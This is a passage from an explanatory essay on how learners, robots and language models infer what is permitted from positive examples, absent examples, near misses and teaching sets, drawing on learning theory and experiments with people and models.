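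The learner never rules anything out, because every possible continuation keeps some probability. A robot using this method would need a cut-off below which it treated an action as forbidden, and the theorem doesn't supply one. Chater and Vitányi also acknowledge that no computer can do the learner's calculations exactly, and that their results don't show that children hear enough language to learn this way.

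*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) objects that the result covers so many languages only because it limits the sequences of examples on which the learner must succeed. It adds that learning with limited time and data still requires a restricted hypothesis class. The first objection seems minor, since few people think that speech comes from a source no computer could imitate. The second is more serious, because a bound of 1.44 million ungrammatical guesses is of little use to a learner that has to speak within a few years.

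### A known background distribution

Engineers may know more about the requests a machine receives than about which ones are permitted. Suppose that requests to the warehouse vehicle follow a known Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) over speed and load. Safe runs alone are then enough to learn a half-plane, such as the rule for a vehicle that tips over when it is both fast and heavy. The learner chooses the half-plane that contains the smallest share of requests while still containing every recorded run.

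Half-planes have finite VC dimension, so after enough runs, the safe settings missed by any half-plane that fits them account for at most a small share ε of requests. The chosen half-plane covers no more requests in total than the true one, so the unsafe settings it includes account for no more requests than the safe settings it misses. Its error is therefore at most 2ε. The same argument works for every class of finite VC dimension.

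Finding the best rule may take a computer too long. Ben-David and colleagues cite efficient algorithms that work when the examples are drawn from a Gaussian distribution and the boundary of the permitted region is not too intricate.

Engineers who know the background can also use it to check whether there is any restriction at all, which matters if they can't rule out that everything is permitted. Lee and colleagues describe an algorithm that compares the recorded runs with a sample of what people would do without restrictions. It can detect whether a rule has removed part of the distribution if a suitable polynomial approximates the rule and the removed part is not too small, since no test can reliably detect a restriction that removes almost nothing.

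### A background that is only roughly known

Usually, engineers have at best a rough substitute for the true distribution of requests, such as records from another warehouse. Lee and colleagues call the true distribution D smooth relative to a reference distribution R if, for known constants σ (above 0 and at most 1) and q (at least 1), every set of items S satisfies

D(S) ≤ R(S)^(1/q) / σ.

So anything very rare among the reference records can't be common among the real requests. For example, if half the reference records match the real requests and the other half are irrelevant, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1.

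Smoothness rules out the distributions that make learners fail in the worst case. In the earlier example, a single forbidden action, one of about a million actions, made up half of all requests. If the reference gives a million actions equal probability, then with σ = 1/2 and q = 1 no action can make up more than two requests in a million, so wrongly permitting a forbidden one adds almost nothing to the error. The hard cases for half-planes put all the runs on an arc. An arc has no area, so a reference spread evenly over the chart gives it zero probability, and the true distribution must too.

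Under this condition, Lee and colleagues need about (d + ln(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q) positive examples to learn a class of finite VC dimension d, and as many reference examples, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of examples needed by 4 when q is 1 and by 16 when q is 2.

Their learner first picks a rule that includes nearly all the positive examples and as few reference examples as possible. This rule may still permit dangerous requests that occur in this warehouse, because the reference may contain many requests that never occur there, and excluding those can be enough to keep the number of included reference examples low. So the learner repeats the search about 1/ε times, each time using only the reference examples from the region where the previous rule might be wrong. It then permits only what all the chosen rules permit. The resulting rule may lie outside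 the hypothesis class, and Lee and colleagues show that a proper learner can't always succeed here.

They also extend the method to a short list of references. Only one has to be suitable, and the learner doesn't need to know which. Ben-David and colleagues mention a 2026 result by Kouridakis and others, a fast algorithm for classes of finite VC dimension on the real line. This would cover rules about a single quantity, such as speed.

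### Emergencies, habits and awkward actions

Horning thought the assumption that examples are drawn independently was almost certainly valid for photographs of particle tracks and perhaps a good approximation for speech, but wrong for some other applications. Safe demonstrations can violate this assumption in several ways.

Some permitted actions are needed only in emergencies. If warehouse drivers have to brake hard once in 10,000 runs, 459 recorded runs have a better than 95% chance of including no hard braking. A learner that assumes a minimum frequency of 0.01 will then conclude that hard braking is forbidden. This errs on the side of caution, but it could cause a collision. To have a 99% chance of seeing hard braking at least once, the learner would need 46,050 runs.

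People also have habits, so their demonstrations are not independent. Suppose nine drivers made the 459 recordings, and each driver either always uses a certain route or never does. If one driver in a hundred uses the route, the chance that none of the nine does is 0.99⁹, or about 91%. For learning whether anyone uses the route, the learner has nine independent examples, not 459. Horning notes that dependence between examples does no harm in the long run if the examples' frequencies still converge to the right values, but more recordings of the same nine drivers won't make them converge to those values.

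Demonstrators may also avoid an action that is legal but awkward, such as reversing down a long aisle. If they never do it, no number of demonstrations will show that it is permitted. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, study learners whose examples need not completely cover any rule in the class. They call items that a rule permits but the source never produces "statistically invisible". If the learner only has to find a rule that covers as many examples as possible, "anything goes" is always a perfect answer. The paper therefore also considers a stricter goal, in which no smaller rule may cover the examples equally well. Suppose the museum's rule is "daily care", but the staff find dusting tedious and never do it. A learner that achieves the stricter goal will settle on "floor care", and more recordings will only make that wrong answer more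 likely.

A poor reference distribution can lead to the opposite mistake. Reference records from a warehouse that handles only light goods contain no heavy loads, so a rule that permits heavy loads includes no more of those records than one that forbids them. The learner may then permit loads that tip the vehicle over.

Wrongly banning a harmless action can lead a learner to permit a dangerous one. Suppose an agent has 10,000 commands, of which at most one is forbidden. The staff never use command 7, because it is awkward, or command 900, because it wipes the disk. The learner has to attribute one of these absences to chance. If it decides that command 7 is the forbidden one, it will permit command 900. The engineers should take the second absence as a warning that their assumption about frequencies may be wrong.

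## What the absence of an example tells a learner

If bleach never appears where a permissive rule would lead a learner to expect it, its absence is evidence that bleaching is forbidden. Linguists call this implicit or indirect negative evidence. The robot that waited 459 demonstrations used this evidence to judge one action at a time, but a Bayesian learner can use it to judge whole rules, often much sooner, because a broad rule gives each permitted item a smaller share of the probability than a narrow rule does.

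### The size principle

Suppose a rule h permits |h| items, and someone draws examples from it independently, with every permitted item equally likely. Each example then has probability 1/|h|, so a sequence of n examples has probability (1/|h|)ⁿ if h permits them all and zero otherwise. With every example, the smaller rules that still fit become more probable relative to the larger ones that still fit. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, call this the size principle. To get each rule's final probability, the learner multiplies the likelihood of the examples under that rule by the rule's prior probability, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across all the rules.

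In the museum, three rules permit sweeping, mopping and dusting, and watching the staff can never refute the two broader ones. But the robot can still compare the rules' probabilities if it starts with equal priors and the staff are equally likely to choose any action the curator allows. If ten demonstrations show only those three actions, "daily care" is (4/3)¹⁰ ≈ 18 times as probable as "full care" and (5/3)¹⁰ ≈ 165 times as probable as "anything goes".

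Instead of picking one rule, the robot can add up the probabilities of all the rules that permit an action. Here, that gives polishing a 5.9% chance of being permitted and bleaching a 0.6% chance.

The odds depend on the ratio of the sizes and grow exponentially with the number of examples. If one box contains 100 settings of a vehicle and another contains those 100 plus 300 more, five examples from the smaller box favour it by 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

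Evidence against a rule that is only slightly too broad is much weaker. Suppose the vehicle's top speed is the only unknown, every speed up to the limit is equally likely, and all limits seemed equally plausible beforehand. If a limit u is at least as high as the fastest run, m, it gives n runs a likelihood proportional to 1/uⁿ. The chance that a higher speed y is permitted is the total likelihood of all limits from y upwards divided by the total from m upwards, which equals (m/y)ⁿ⁻¹. After ten runs, the fastest at 2 metres per second, the chance that 5 metres per second is permitted is about 1 in 3,800, but the chance that 2.1 is permitted is 64%.

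Nobody can draw evenly from an infinite list, so this simple formula doesn't cover "no limits" or an endless list of commands. In those cases, each rule must include its own probabilities, as Horning's grammars do.

### One forbidden command in a hundred

For an agent with 100 commands, each example of a command other than a₇ favours the rule that forbids only a₇ over "all permitted" by just 100 to 99. The odds after n examples are (100/99)ⁿ, which first exceeds 20 at n = 299. Odds of 100 to 1 take 459 examples, the same number as before, because the calculation is the same. With 10,000 commands, reaching odds of just 20 to 1 takes 29,956 examples.

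The learner also has to consider every other command that might be the forbidden one. Suppose it gives "all permitted" a 50% chance beforehand and divides the other 50% evenly among the 100 possible prohibitions. Each prohibition then starts out 1/100 as probable as "all permitted". If everything is permitted, 299 random examples will still miss about five commands on average. For each of the five corresponding prohibitions, the examples raise that ratio by a factor of 20, to about 1/5, so together the five are about as probable as "all permitted".

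Each unseen command therefore has about a 10% chance of being forbidden. An agent that uses every command with a better than even chance of being permitted will use all five, although there is about an even chance that one of them wipes the disk. If 917 examples leave only one command unseen, the chance that it is forbidden rises to about 99%.

Implicit negative evidence therefore gives a learner strong reason to reject rules that are far too broad, but little reason to infer a single small prohibition. This is a problem for safety because that prohibition may be the one that matters.

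### Strong and weak sampling

The size principle assumes strong sampling, in which someone draws the examples from the items that the true rule permits. Under weak sampling, someone picks items without regard to the rule and then finds out whether the rule permits each one.

Suppose an inspector picks vehicle settings at random from a list of 1,000 and looks up whether each is permitted. The chance of picking any particular setting is 1 in 1,000 whatever the rule is, so every rule that fits the labels has the same likelihood. Finding five permitted settings, all inside the smaller box, therefore doesn't change the odds between the two boxes. Similarly, if a driver would never exceed 2 metres per second whatever the limit, that driver's runs are no evidence about whether 5 metres per second is allowed.

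If the inspector throws away the forbidden settings and passes on only the permitted ones, the learner again has strong sampling, because the remaining settings are a random sample of those the true rule permits. A learner therefore needs to know how the records were compiled as well as what they contain.

### Experiments with people

Joshua Tenenbaum tested these ideas in the late 1990s with the number game. Participants see a few numbers between 1 and 100, supposedly produced by a computer program, and judge which others the program would produce. The number 2 fits both "powers of two", which has seven members in this range, and "even numbers", which has 50. The size principle favours powers of two by about 7 to 1 after 2 alone, and by 364 to 1 after 2, 16 and 4.

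Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, analysed a collection of such judgments, in which 606 people responded to 255 sets of one to four numbers. The analysis used the 146 sets that fitted at least two of 33 candidate rules. The more numbers people saw, the more closely their answers matched the smallest rule that fitted, although the trend was weaker than for an ideal Bayesian learner.

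Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, found a similar pattern in three experiments with adults and children. They showed participants one or more objects with a made-up name and asked which other objects had the same name. If someone calls a single Dalmatian a "fep", the word could mean Dalmatians or dogs in general. If the first three feps are all Dalmatians, that would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant dogs, and participants more often concluded that it meant Dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum reported separately that how far adults and children generalized depended on how the examples had been chosen.

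Spencer, Perone and colleagues, in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, found the effect when participants saw the examples side by side, but not when they saw them one after another. The formula predicts no difference, since the likelihood is the same either way. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank later ran 12 experiments with 600 participants and reproduced both results. They traced the discrepancy to the order of the trials rather than the timing of the examples.

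Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, asked people to judge how widely a property extends. They followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but even then they didn't follow it consistently.

People may assume a mixture of strong and weak sampling. In 2012, Navarro, Dry and Lee proposed a model in which the learner believes that a fraction θ of the examples are drawn from the |h| items that fit rule h, and the rest from all N items. An example that fits h then has probability θ/|h| + (1 − θ)/N. In two experiments on simple problems with a single quantity, most people's answers fitted such a mixture, but θ varied widely between individuals.

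Even a small θ can matter. If the vehicle has 1,000 settings, five examples favour the box of 100 over the box of 400 by about 307 to 1 when θ is one half, and still by about 12 to 1 when θ is one tenth.

The effect of extra examples also depends on the task. Standard models of categorization predict that a category with more examples will attract more new items, which is the opposite of what the size principle predicts. In *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) found that extra examples usually narrowed people's judgments when they had to decide how far one category extended, but not in the same way when they had to sort items between categories.

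Assumptions about the source also affect how people use explicit negative examples. Suppose you hear that violins have some property, and you wonder whether cellos do too. If someone picked bricks at random, learning that bricks lack the property shouldn't make you more confident that cellos have it. But if a helpful person chose to mention bricks, the contrast suggests that musical instruments in general have the property.

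Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues observed this pattern in three experiments in *How do people learn from negative evidence?* (2015). A negative example from a different category made people more willing to generalize when they thought a helpful communicator had chosen the facts, but not when they thought the facts were a random sample. In two of the four experiments in *Negative evidence and inductive generalisation* (2007), preschoolers, young schoolchildren and adults also generalized more readily from a positive and a negative example together than from a positive one alone.

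### Experiments with language models

With a language model, researchers can test directly whether a learner uses implicit negative evidence, because they can remove sentences from the training text and train the model again. They can't remove sentences from a child's upbringing.

English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting". They also accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", although most have probably never heard anyone say it. Leong and Linzen (2023), in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, closely matched people's judgments about which verbs resist the passive.

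To find out how a model could learn this, Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, trained models of the same design on 100 million words. In this text, their software found "drop" in 3,279 active and 1,146 passive sentences, but "last" in 723 active and only 4 passive ones. If "last" had been passive as often as "drop", about 188 of its 727 sentences would have been passive. A verb as rare as "defenestrate" appears too seldom for the absence of a passive to mean much.

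Leong and Linzen then deleted most of the passive sentences containing ordinary verbs. In one version, for example, 18 passive sentences with "drop" remained. They retrained the models on 12 such altered texts. Every time, the affected verb's passive became less acceptable relative to its active form, but usually not as unacceptable as the passive of a verb like "last". The frequency of the passive therefore matters, but the models also rely on something else, possibly the verb's meaning.

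A final experiment added an invented verb that appeared in up to 2,000 active sentences and never in the passive. The more often it appeared, the wider the gap between its active and passive scores. This may not be evidence of learning from absence, because the scores of sentences with the new verb rose overall as it became more familiar. The active scores could have risen more than the passive ones, without the passive ever becoming less probable.

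A 2026 dispute over a more specific kind of implicit evidence stems from the same measurement problem. According to the preemption theory, children learn not to say "Tom laughed me" because they keep hearing "Tom made me laugh" in situations where the shorter form would have worked. According to the competing theory, entrenchment, every use of "laugh" they hear contributes to this learning in the same way.

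Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, argue that language models learn by preemption. They trained GPT-2 further on 5,000 sentences in which the usual form of ten verbs, such as "donated the books to the library", was three times as frequent as before. The unusual form became 0.73 bits per word more surprising relative to the usual one. When they tripled the unusual form instead, the gap shrank by only 0.29 bits. They take this asymmetry as evidence of preemption, but acknowledge that it may be partly because the usual form already dominated the original training text.

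Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, object that extra training on the usual form makes that form more probable, which widens the gap in probability between the usual and unusual forms even if the model has learned nothing about the unusual one. They therefore measured only the probability of the wrong sentence.

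Researchers trained small models on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs, they removed sentences like "she made him laugh" from one version of the text and an equal number of the verb's other uses from another. If preemption were at work, removing the competing sentences should have made sentences like "Tommy laughed Mary" more probable, but for most of the verbs they became less probable.

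Wang and colleagues suggest that the models treat the two forms as related because verbs such as "boil" occur in both ("boil the water" and "make the water boil"). A sentence that was supposed to count against "laughed Mary" would then count slightly in its favour. When the researchers removed all 7,452 sentences of this type, for every verb, the results shifted as preemption predicts, but the effect was generally weak. The models were small and trained on little text, so larger ones may behave differently.

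English speakers say "the cat that was asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", and they do the same with made-up adjectives of this kind. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would likewise avoid "the asneld cat". They conclude that even the largest models they tried, which included GPT-5.4, don't appear to use negative evidence when choosing between forms for new words. They point out that text doesn't record the combinations people avoided. But children don't hear such a record either, so this alone can't explain why people learn the restriction and models don't.

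Padmanabhan and colleagues also tested five language models on the number game, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o. They found little sign of the size principle when they only asked whether the program would produce a given number. Llama-3-8B answered yes 85% of the time, compared with 24% for people. When the question also listed each number's properties, such as being even or a power of two, GPT-4o's answers came close to people's. GPT-4o could already identify nearly all of these properties, so it apparently had not been comparing the possible rules unless prompted to.

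Those five models are now old, and newer ones generally reason more like people. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, with people on 258 psychological experiments on commonsense reasoning. Larger and more recent models matched people's answers better, but a wide gap remained. On the text experiments, the squared correlation between the best model's answers and people's averaged 0.59, compared with 0.93 between the answers of two halves of the human participants.

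### Why an example may be missing

The size principle does not determine which rules a learner should consider. The smallest rule that fits any set of examples permits only those examples. After the numbers 2, 8, 16 and 64, the likelihood favours "just these four numbers" over "powers of two" by (7/4)⁴, or about 9 to 1. A learner will generalize only if its prior gives such arbitrary lists very little weight. But a real safety rule may look arbitrary, such as permission to use every command except one, and a prior that favours tidy rules will then make the learner less likely to infer the correct rule.

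Habits weaken the evidence too. If a driver makes the same run five times out of habit, the odds between the two boxes should be 4 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1.

People don't choose evenly among permitted actions, either. "Full care" and "anything goes" differ only in whether they permit bleaching. After ten demonstrations without bleach, a robot that assumes people choose evenly will calculate odds of (5/4)¹⁰, or about 9 to 1, in favour of a ban. If the staff would use bleach only once in 1,000 actions even when allowed, the correct odds are about 1.01 to 1, so the robot is too cautious. A learner can make the opposite mistake if it assumes that a dangerous action would be rare even if allowed, and so dismisses its absence as chance.

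Often the demonstrator has a reason for leaving something out. If a manager has told the staff to record only light loads, a thousand recordings of light loads are no evidence that heavy loads are forbidden. The recordings may look the same with or without a ban, so the engineers have to find out what the staff were told to record.

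## Learning from near misses

A near miss is a negative example that differs from a positive one in a single relevant respect. It can immediately refute a rule that is only slightly too broad, while the absence of an example is weak evidence against such a rule. Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, made the idea famous with a program that learned what an arch is from scenes of toy blocks.

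### Winston's arch

The program represents a scene as a network of parts and the relations between them. It uses the network for the first arch as its initial description of an arch, compares each new scene with that description, and revises it according to the difference it finds and the teacher's label.

| Scene | Label | Change to the description |
|---|---|---|
| two separate pillars with a brick (the lintel) on top | arch | the program stores the scene |
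| the same, but the pillars touch | not an arch | the pillars must not touch |
| the pillars stand apart, but the lintel is gone from the top | not an arch | the pillars must support the lintel |
| a wedge lies on top instead of a brick | arch | the top may be a brick or a wedge |

A positive example makes the description more general, because a difference between two arches can't be essential to being an arch. A near miss makes the description stricter, because the program adds a "must not" condition for a relation that only the near miss has and a "must" condition for a relation that only the description has. In a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, Winston contrasts the program with methods that need thousands of examples and says it learns "something definite from every example".

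That depends on a teacher who changes one thing at a time. Suppose the second scene had been a wedge lying on the floor beside two touching pillars. It differs from the arch in the shape of the top piece, the missing support and the touching pillars. The label "not an arch" shows that at least one of these differences matters, which leaves seven possible combinations. If the program treated all three as relevant, it would conclude that the top has to be a brick and wrongly reject the arch in the last row.

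### The general boundary

Tom Mitchell's version-space method makes it possible to count how many candidate rules a near miss eliminates. The method keeps a specific boundary, which holds the strictest rules that fit the examples, and a general boundary, which holds the most permissive ones. Positive examples loosen the specific boundary, and negative examples tighten the general one. When both boundaries contain only the same rule, the learner has identified it.

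Suppose the museum robot is learning when it may mop. Four things vary: the floor is tile or wood, the gallery is closed or open, the water is cold or hot, and it is morning or evening. The rule is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold. The curator's rule is "tile and closed".

| Example | Label | Rules that still fit | General boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| tile, closed, cold, morning | permitted | 16 | no conditions |
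| wood, closed, cold, morning | forbidden | 8 | tile |
| tile, open, cold, morning | forbidden | 4 | tile and closed |
| tile, closed, hot, evening | permitted | 1 | tile and closed |

After the first example, each of the four observed values may or may not be a condition, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Each near miss halves that number.

Now suppose the second example had been mopping wood in an open gallery with hot water in the evening. This differs from the first example in every respect, so it refutes only the rule with no conditions. Fifteen rules remain, and the general boundary splits into four rules with one condition each. A negative example that differs from the first positive example in d respects refutes one in 2ᵈ of the rules that fitted the positive one.

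Whether an example is a near miss also depends on what the learner already knows. Mopping wood in a closed gallery with hot water in the evening differs from the first example in floor, water and time. But once the learner has seen the last row of the table, it knows that water and time don't matter, so the floor must be what makes this example negative.

This is why a learner of conjunctions can ignore distant negative examples. If a set of examples rules out every rule except "tile and closed", some negative example must have refuted the looser rule "closed". That example had a closed gallery but a wooden floor, so it broke only the tile condition, which makes it a near miss. The same reasoning applies to every other condition. Smith and Rosenbloom prove a similar result in *Incremental Non-Backtracking Focusing* for concepts whose features form tree-shaped hierarchies: if all the examples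 determine the concept, the positive examples and near misses alone do too. Their algorithm's running time grows only with the product of the numbers of positive examples, negative examples and features.

Distant negatives can also make the general boundary too large for a learner to store in full. *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* cites a 1988 result by David Haussler that the boundary can grow exponentially with the data, even for simple conjunctions. With 40 features, 20 negative examples could each differ from a positive example in a separate pair of features. Each rule on the boundary must test one feature from each pair to exclude all the negatives, so the boundary contains 2²⁰ rules, more than a million. If the 20 negatives were near misses, each differing from the positive example in a different single feature, the boundary would contain only one rule.

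### Four near misses for a box

Suppose the warehouse vehicle's true limits are 2 to 4 metres per second and 100 to 300 kilograms, in whole units. Safe runs at two opposite corners show that everything inside the box is permitted, but any larger box still fits. Four near misses rule out all of the larger boxes:

- 1 metre per second with 200 kilograms
- 5 metres per second with 200 kilograms
- 3 metres per second with 99 kilograms
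- 3 metres per second with 301 kilograms

Each near miss fixes one side of the rectangle. Every side needs one, because a rectangle one unit wider on an untested side would still fit the examples. With n quantities there are 2n sides, so the learner needs 2n near misses.

An accident at 5 metres per second with 301 kilograms would show only that the vehicle was too fast, too heavy, or both. An accident at 10 metres per second with 200 kilograms would show that the vehicle was too fast, but the top safe speed could still be anywhere from 4 to 9 metres per second.

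In the one-forbidden-action class, closeness makes no difference, because any negative example identifies the rule.

### Do people learn more from close comparisons?

The theory predicts that near misses should be close to positive examples, while positive examples should be far from one another. When two permitted items differ in many ways, the learner can infer that none of those differences matters, but when a permitted and a forbidden item differ in many ways, the learner can infer only that at least one difference does. *Comparison processes in category learning* analyses the two kinds of comparison and concludes that they differ "both qualitatively and quantitatively".

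Experiments with people have produced broadly similar results. According to *Adaptively triggered comparisons enhance perceptual category learning*, a study of how people learn faces, earlier research found that comparing items from different categories helps most when the categories are very similar, and may help little or not at all when they are dissimilar.

Thibaut and Witt (2015), in *Young children's learning of relational categories*, found the opposite for positive examples. They taught children aged three and a half a new word for a relation, such as "cutter for". Some children saw similar pairs, such as a knife with a watermelon and another knife with an orange. Others saw more varied pairs, such as an axe with a tree and a saw with a log. The children who saw similar pairs generalized at random, while those who saw varied pairs learned the relation. Variety helped only when the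 pairs showed associations the children knew well.

A distant negative example can still be useful if a helpful speaker picked it for a reason, as in the experiments by Voorspoels and colleagues. It shows which broad category the speaker has in mind, but not where the category ends.

### Experiments with language models

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested near misses on multiple-choice questions. They trained two versions of the same language model, one on questions with correct answers and the other on questions with wrong answers. The combined system answers a test question by picking the option to which the first version assigns a high probability and the second a low one. With this setup, they could vary the number and kind of negative examples without changing the positive ones.

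On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model Mistral-7B scored 60% before this training. Training on correct answers to 6,615 questions raised its score to 66%, and adding an equal number of wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of the gain came when the number of wrong answers increased from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. The jump appeared even without training on correct answers.

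Hamdan and Yuret then compared three kinds of wrong answer. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the near miss was "salt water", one of the question's options. The others were a wrong answer to a different science question ("reduce the energy requirements") and a phrase from an unrelated test ("is playing the piano"). The more plausible the wrong answers were, the more they helped. But even the unrelated phrases brought the score to about 70%, higher than with correct answers alone.

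They argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't contain much new science, so the model must already have had the knowledge and only needed to learn to separate true answers from plausible ones. Training on correct answers had barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. However, the wrong options in the test came from the same source as the near misses in training, so the model may partly have learned how examiners write wrong options. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues, the score rose from 85% to 96%, but a computer had written the wrong endings and people had written the right ones, so a model could raise its score by recognizing machine-written text. The experiments also covered only models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the two-part system can't easily write answers of its own.

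*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) gives reason to take the worry about style seriously. It trained a search model to find duplicates across languages and measured how often the model's top result was correct. The score was 10.3% with verified counterexamples as negatives, 17.0% with near misses that a language model had written from an unrelated prompt, and 20.7% with near misses from the prompt designed for the task. So nearly two-thirds of the improvement over verified counterexamples came from using negatives that a language model had written, regardless of the prompt.

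Training on near misses can also make a model worse at distinctions other than the one they teach. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) added pairs of sentences with nearly the same words but different meanings to the training of another search model. The pairs differed in a negation, in word order or in a spatial relation, and made up 19% of the training examples. The model then generalized less well. A search model has to judge thousands of kinds of similarity at once, and training it to separate near-identical sentences can interfere with the others. Winston's program did not have this problem, because each near miss changed only one condition in the program's description.

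In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied how well one language model can convey a concept to another, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. When the models could convey a concept at all, definitions and explanations worked best. Spangher and colleagues had expected examples to work for the remaining concepts, but they found only limited evidence of this.

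Engineers who train chatbots also have to choose negative examples. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. *DCRM* (2025) scores each pair by the difference in quality between the responses, relative to how much they differ in wording and probability. This is close to a numerical version of Winston's criterion. But *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred response matters most. It cites experiments in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

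Together, these results most clearly support using near misses when the model will later have to make the same fine distinction. They don't show that a close negative example is better for every purpose.

### Pairs without labels

A near miss comes with a label identifying the forbidden item. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Xiaoyu Li and colleagues study learning without that label. Their learner sees pairs of items and knows that exactly one item in each pair is permitted, but not which. The two items need not be similar. Every permitted item eventually appears in some pair.

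If all the pairs are correct, a learner can identify fewer classes from them than from positive examples. Suppose the museum's rule is either "floor care" (sweep and mop) or "restoration" (polish and bleach). One positive example shows which rule is true. But the pairs {sweep, polish} and {mop, bleach} fit both rules, because each pair contains one action from each rule, so the learner could see them forever without finding out which is true.

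Li and colleagues prove that, for countable classes of rules that each permit something but not everything, such pairs are enough exactly when two conditions hold. The class must be identifiable from a text, and any two rules must share an item and together permit every item, unless one rule contains the other. A pair that includes an item both rules permit then eliminates the wrong rule. The true rule forbids the item's partner, so the wrong rule must permit both, but one member of a correct pair must be forbidden. Finite boxes fail the second condition because any two of them leave some settings that neither permits.

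The class of rules that forbid exactly one action passes this test. If a₇ is forbidden, every correct pair contains it. After the pair {a₇, a₁}, the learner knows that every other action is permitted. A second pair, {a₇, a₂}, shows with certainty that a₇ is the forbidden action, which no finite number of positive examples could do.

Pairs have a larger advantage when the data contain errors. Suppose a text may include one forbidden action by mistake. The list a₁, a₂, a₃, … of all actions is then a possible text for every rule in the class, since each rule forbids just one action. The learner can see the same list whichever rule is true, so it can't reliably identify the true rule.

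With pairs, the learner can count how many pairs each action is missing from and guess that the action with the lowest count is forbidden. Suppose it sees {a₇, a₁}, {a₇, a₂}, {a₁, a₄}, {a₇, a₃}, {a₇, a₄} and {a₇, a₅}, where the third pair is wrong. The action a₇ is missing from one pair, a₁ and a₄ from four, and a₂, a₃ and a₅ from five. The count for a₇ never exceeds the number of wrong pairs. Every other count keeps growing, because each new permitted action has to appear with a₇. The method therefore works for any finite number of errors, even if the learner doesn't know that number.

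But Li and colleagues also construct classes that a learner can identify from a text with a fixed number of errors but not from pairs, even if all the pairs are correct. If the number of wrong pairs grows without limit, however slowly, an adversary can make any two rules indistinguishable.

### A safe run beside an unsafe one

If a robot has an accident while crossing ten cells of a floor plan, we know only that at least one of the ten is unsafe. But if another robot has safely crossed nine of the same cells, the tenth must be the unsafe one. An unrelated crash across the building would have given no information about that cell.

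This reasoning assumes that the recordings include every difference that matters. If the floor was wet during the unsafe run and nobody recorded it, the learner will wrongly infer that the tenth cell made the run unsafe. The robot will then avoid that harmless cell but drive over wet floors elsewhere. Engineers can guard against this by repeating both runs under the same conditions, preferably in a simulator.

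Contrast can also help when the runs are not matched one to one. *OSIL* (2026) trains simulated robots on ordinary recordings and a set of runs labelled as non-preferred. Adding a contrastive term to the training lowered the robots' penalties for safety violations in every task but one, without reducing the overall reward.

Another approach is to look for safe runs that come close to the boundary. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) picks a point that its current model classifies as unsafe, then looks for the nearest start and goal points that are probably safe. A demonstrator who wants a short route between them is likely to pass close to the edge of the unsafe region. The run is still only a positive example, so it reveals the edge only if the demonstrator would otherwise have taken a more direct route.

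## How many negative examples a helpful teacher must show

A near miss is most useful when a teacher who knows the rule picks it. The teaching dimension measures how few examples such a teacher needs when the learner knows only the hypothesis class. Goldman and Kearns (1992) defined it in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, and Shinohara and Miyano developed the same framework independently.

A teaching set for a rule is a set of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other rule in the class. Each rule has a smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of the class is the size of the largest of these. In symbols, TD(H) = max_{h ∈ H} min |T|, where T ranges over the teaching sets for h.

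A teacher and learner could cheat by numbering the rules in advance and having the teacher show item 7 to mean rule 7. Goldman and Kearns prevent this by requiring the examples to lead every learner that outputs a rule fitting them to the correct rule.

In the museum, a ban on sweeping is enough to teach "restoration", because the other four rules all permit sweeping. Those four rules need two examples each. For "daily care", the curator can permit dusting and forbid polishing. The teaching dimension of the class is therefore 2.

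In larger classes, the smallest teaching set can be hard to find. Each example eliminates some of the wrong rules, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate them all. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known. But a teacher who always picks the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules needs at most a logarithmic factor more examples than the minimum.

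### Boxes and forbidden actions

For the warehouse vehicle, safe runs at two opposite corners of the box and one unsafe run just outside each of its four sides form a teaching set. These six examples are enough whether the box contains a few hundred settings or millions.

Goldman and Kearns prove that a box with limits on d quantities generally needs 2 positive and 2d negative examples, so ten quantities require 22 examples. One positive example is too few, because a box containing only that setting would also fit. A side at the edge of the domain needs no negative example, so if the vehicle can't physically exceed its permitted top speed, five examples are enough.

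The one-forbidden-action class is much harder to teach. With N actions, one negative example is enough to teach "all except a₇", but teaching "all permitted" takes all N positive examples, because each one eliminates only one rule. For an agent with 10,000 commands, the teaching dimension is therefore 10,000, although the VC dimension is 1. No class with the same number of rules can have a higher teaching dimension, since one example per wrong rule is always enough. If "all permitted" is removed from the class, the teaching dimension falls to 1.

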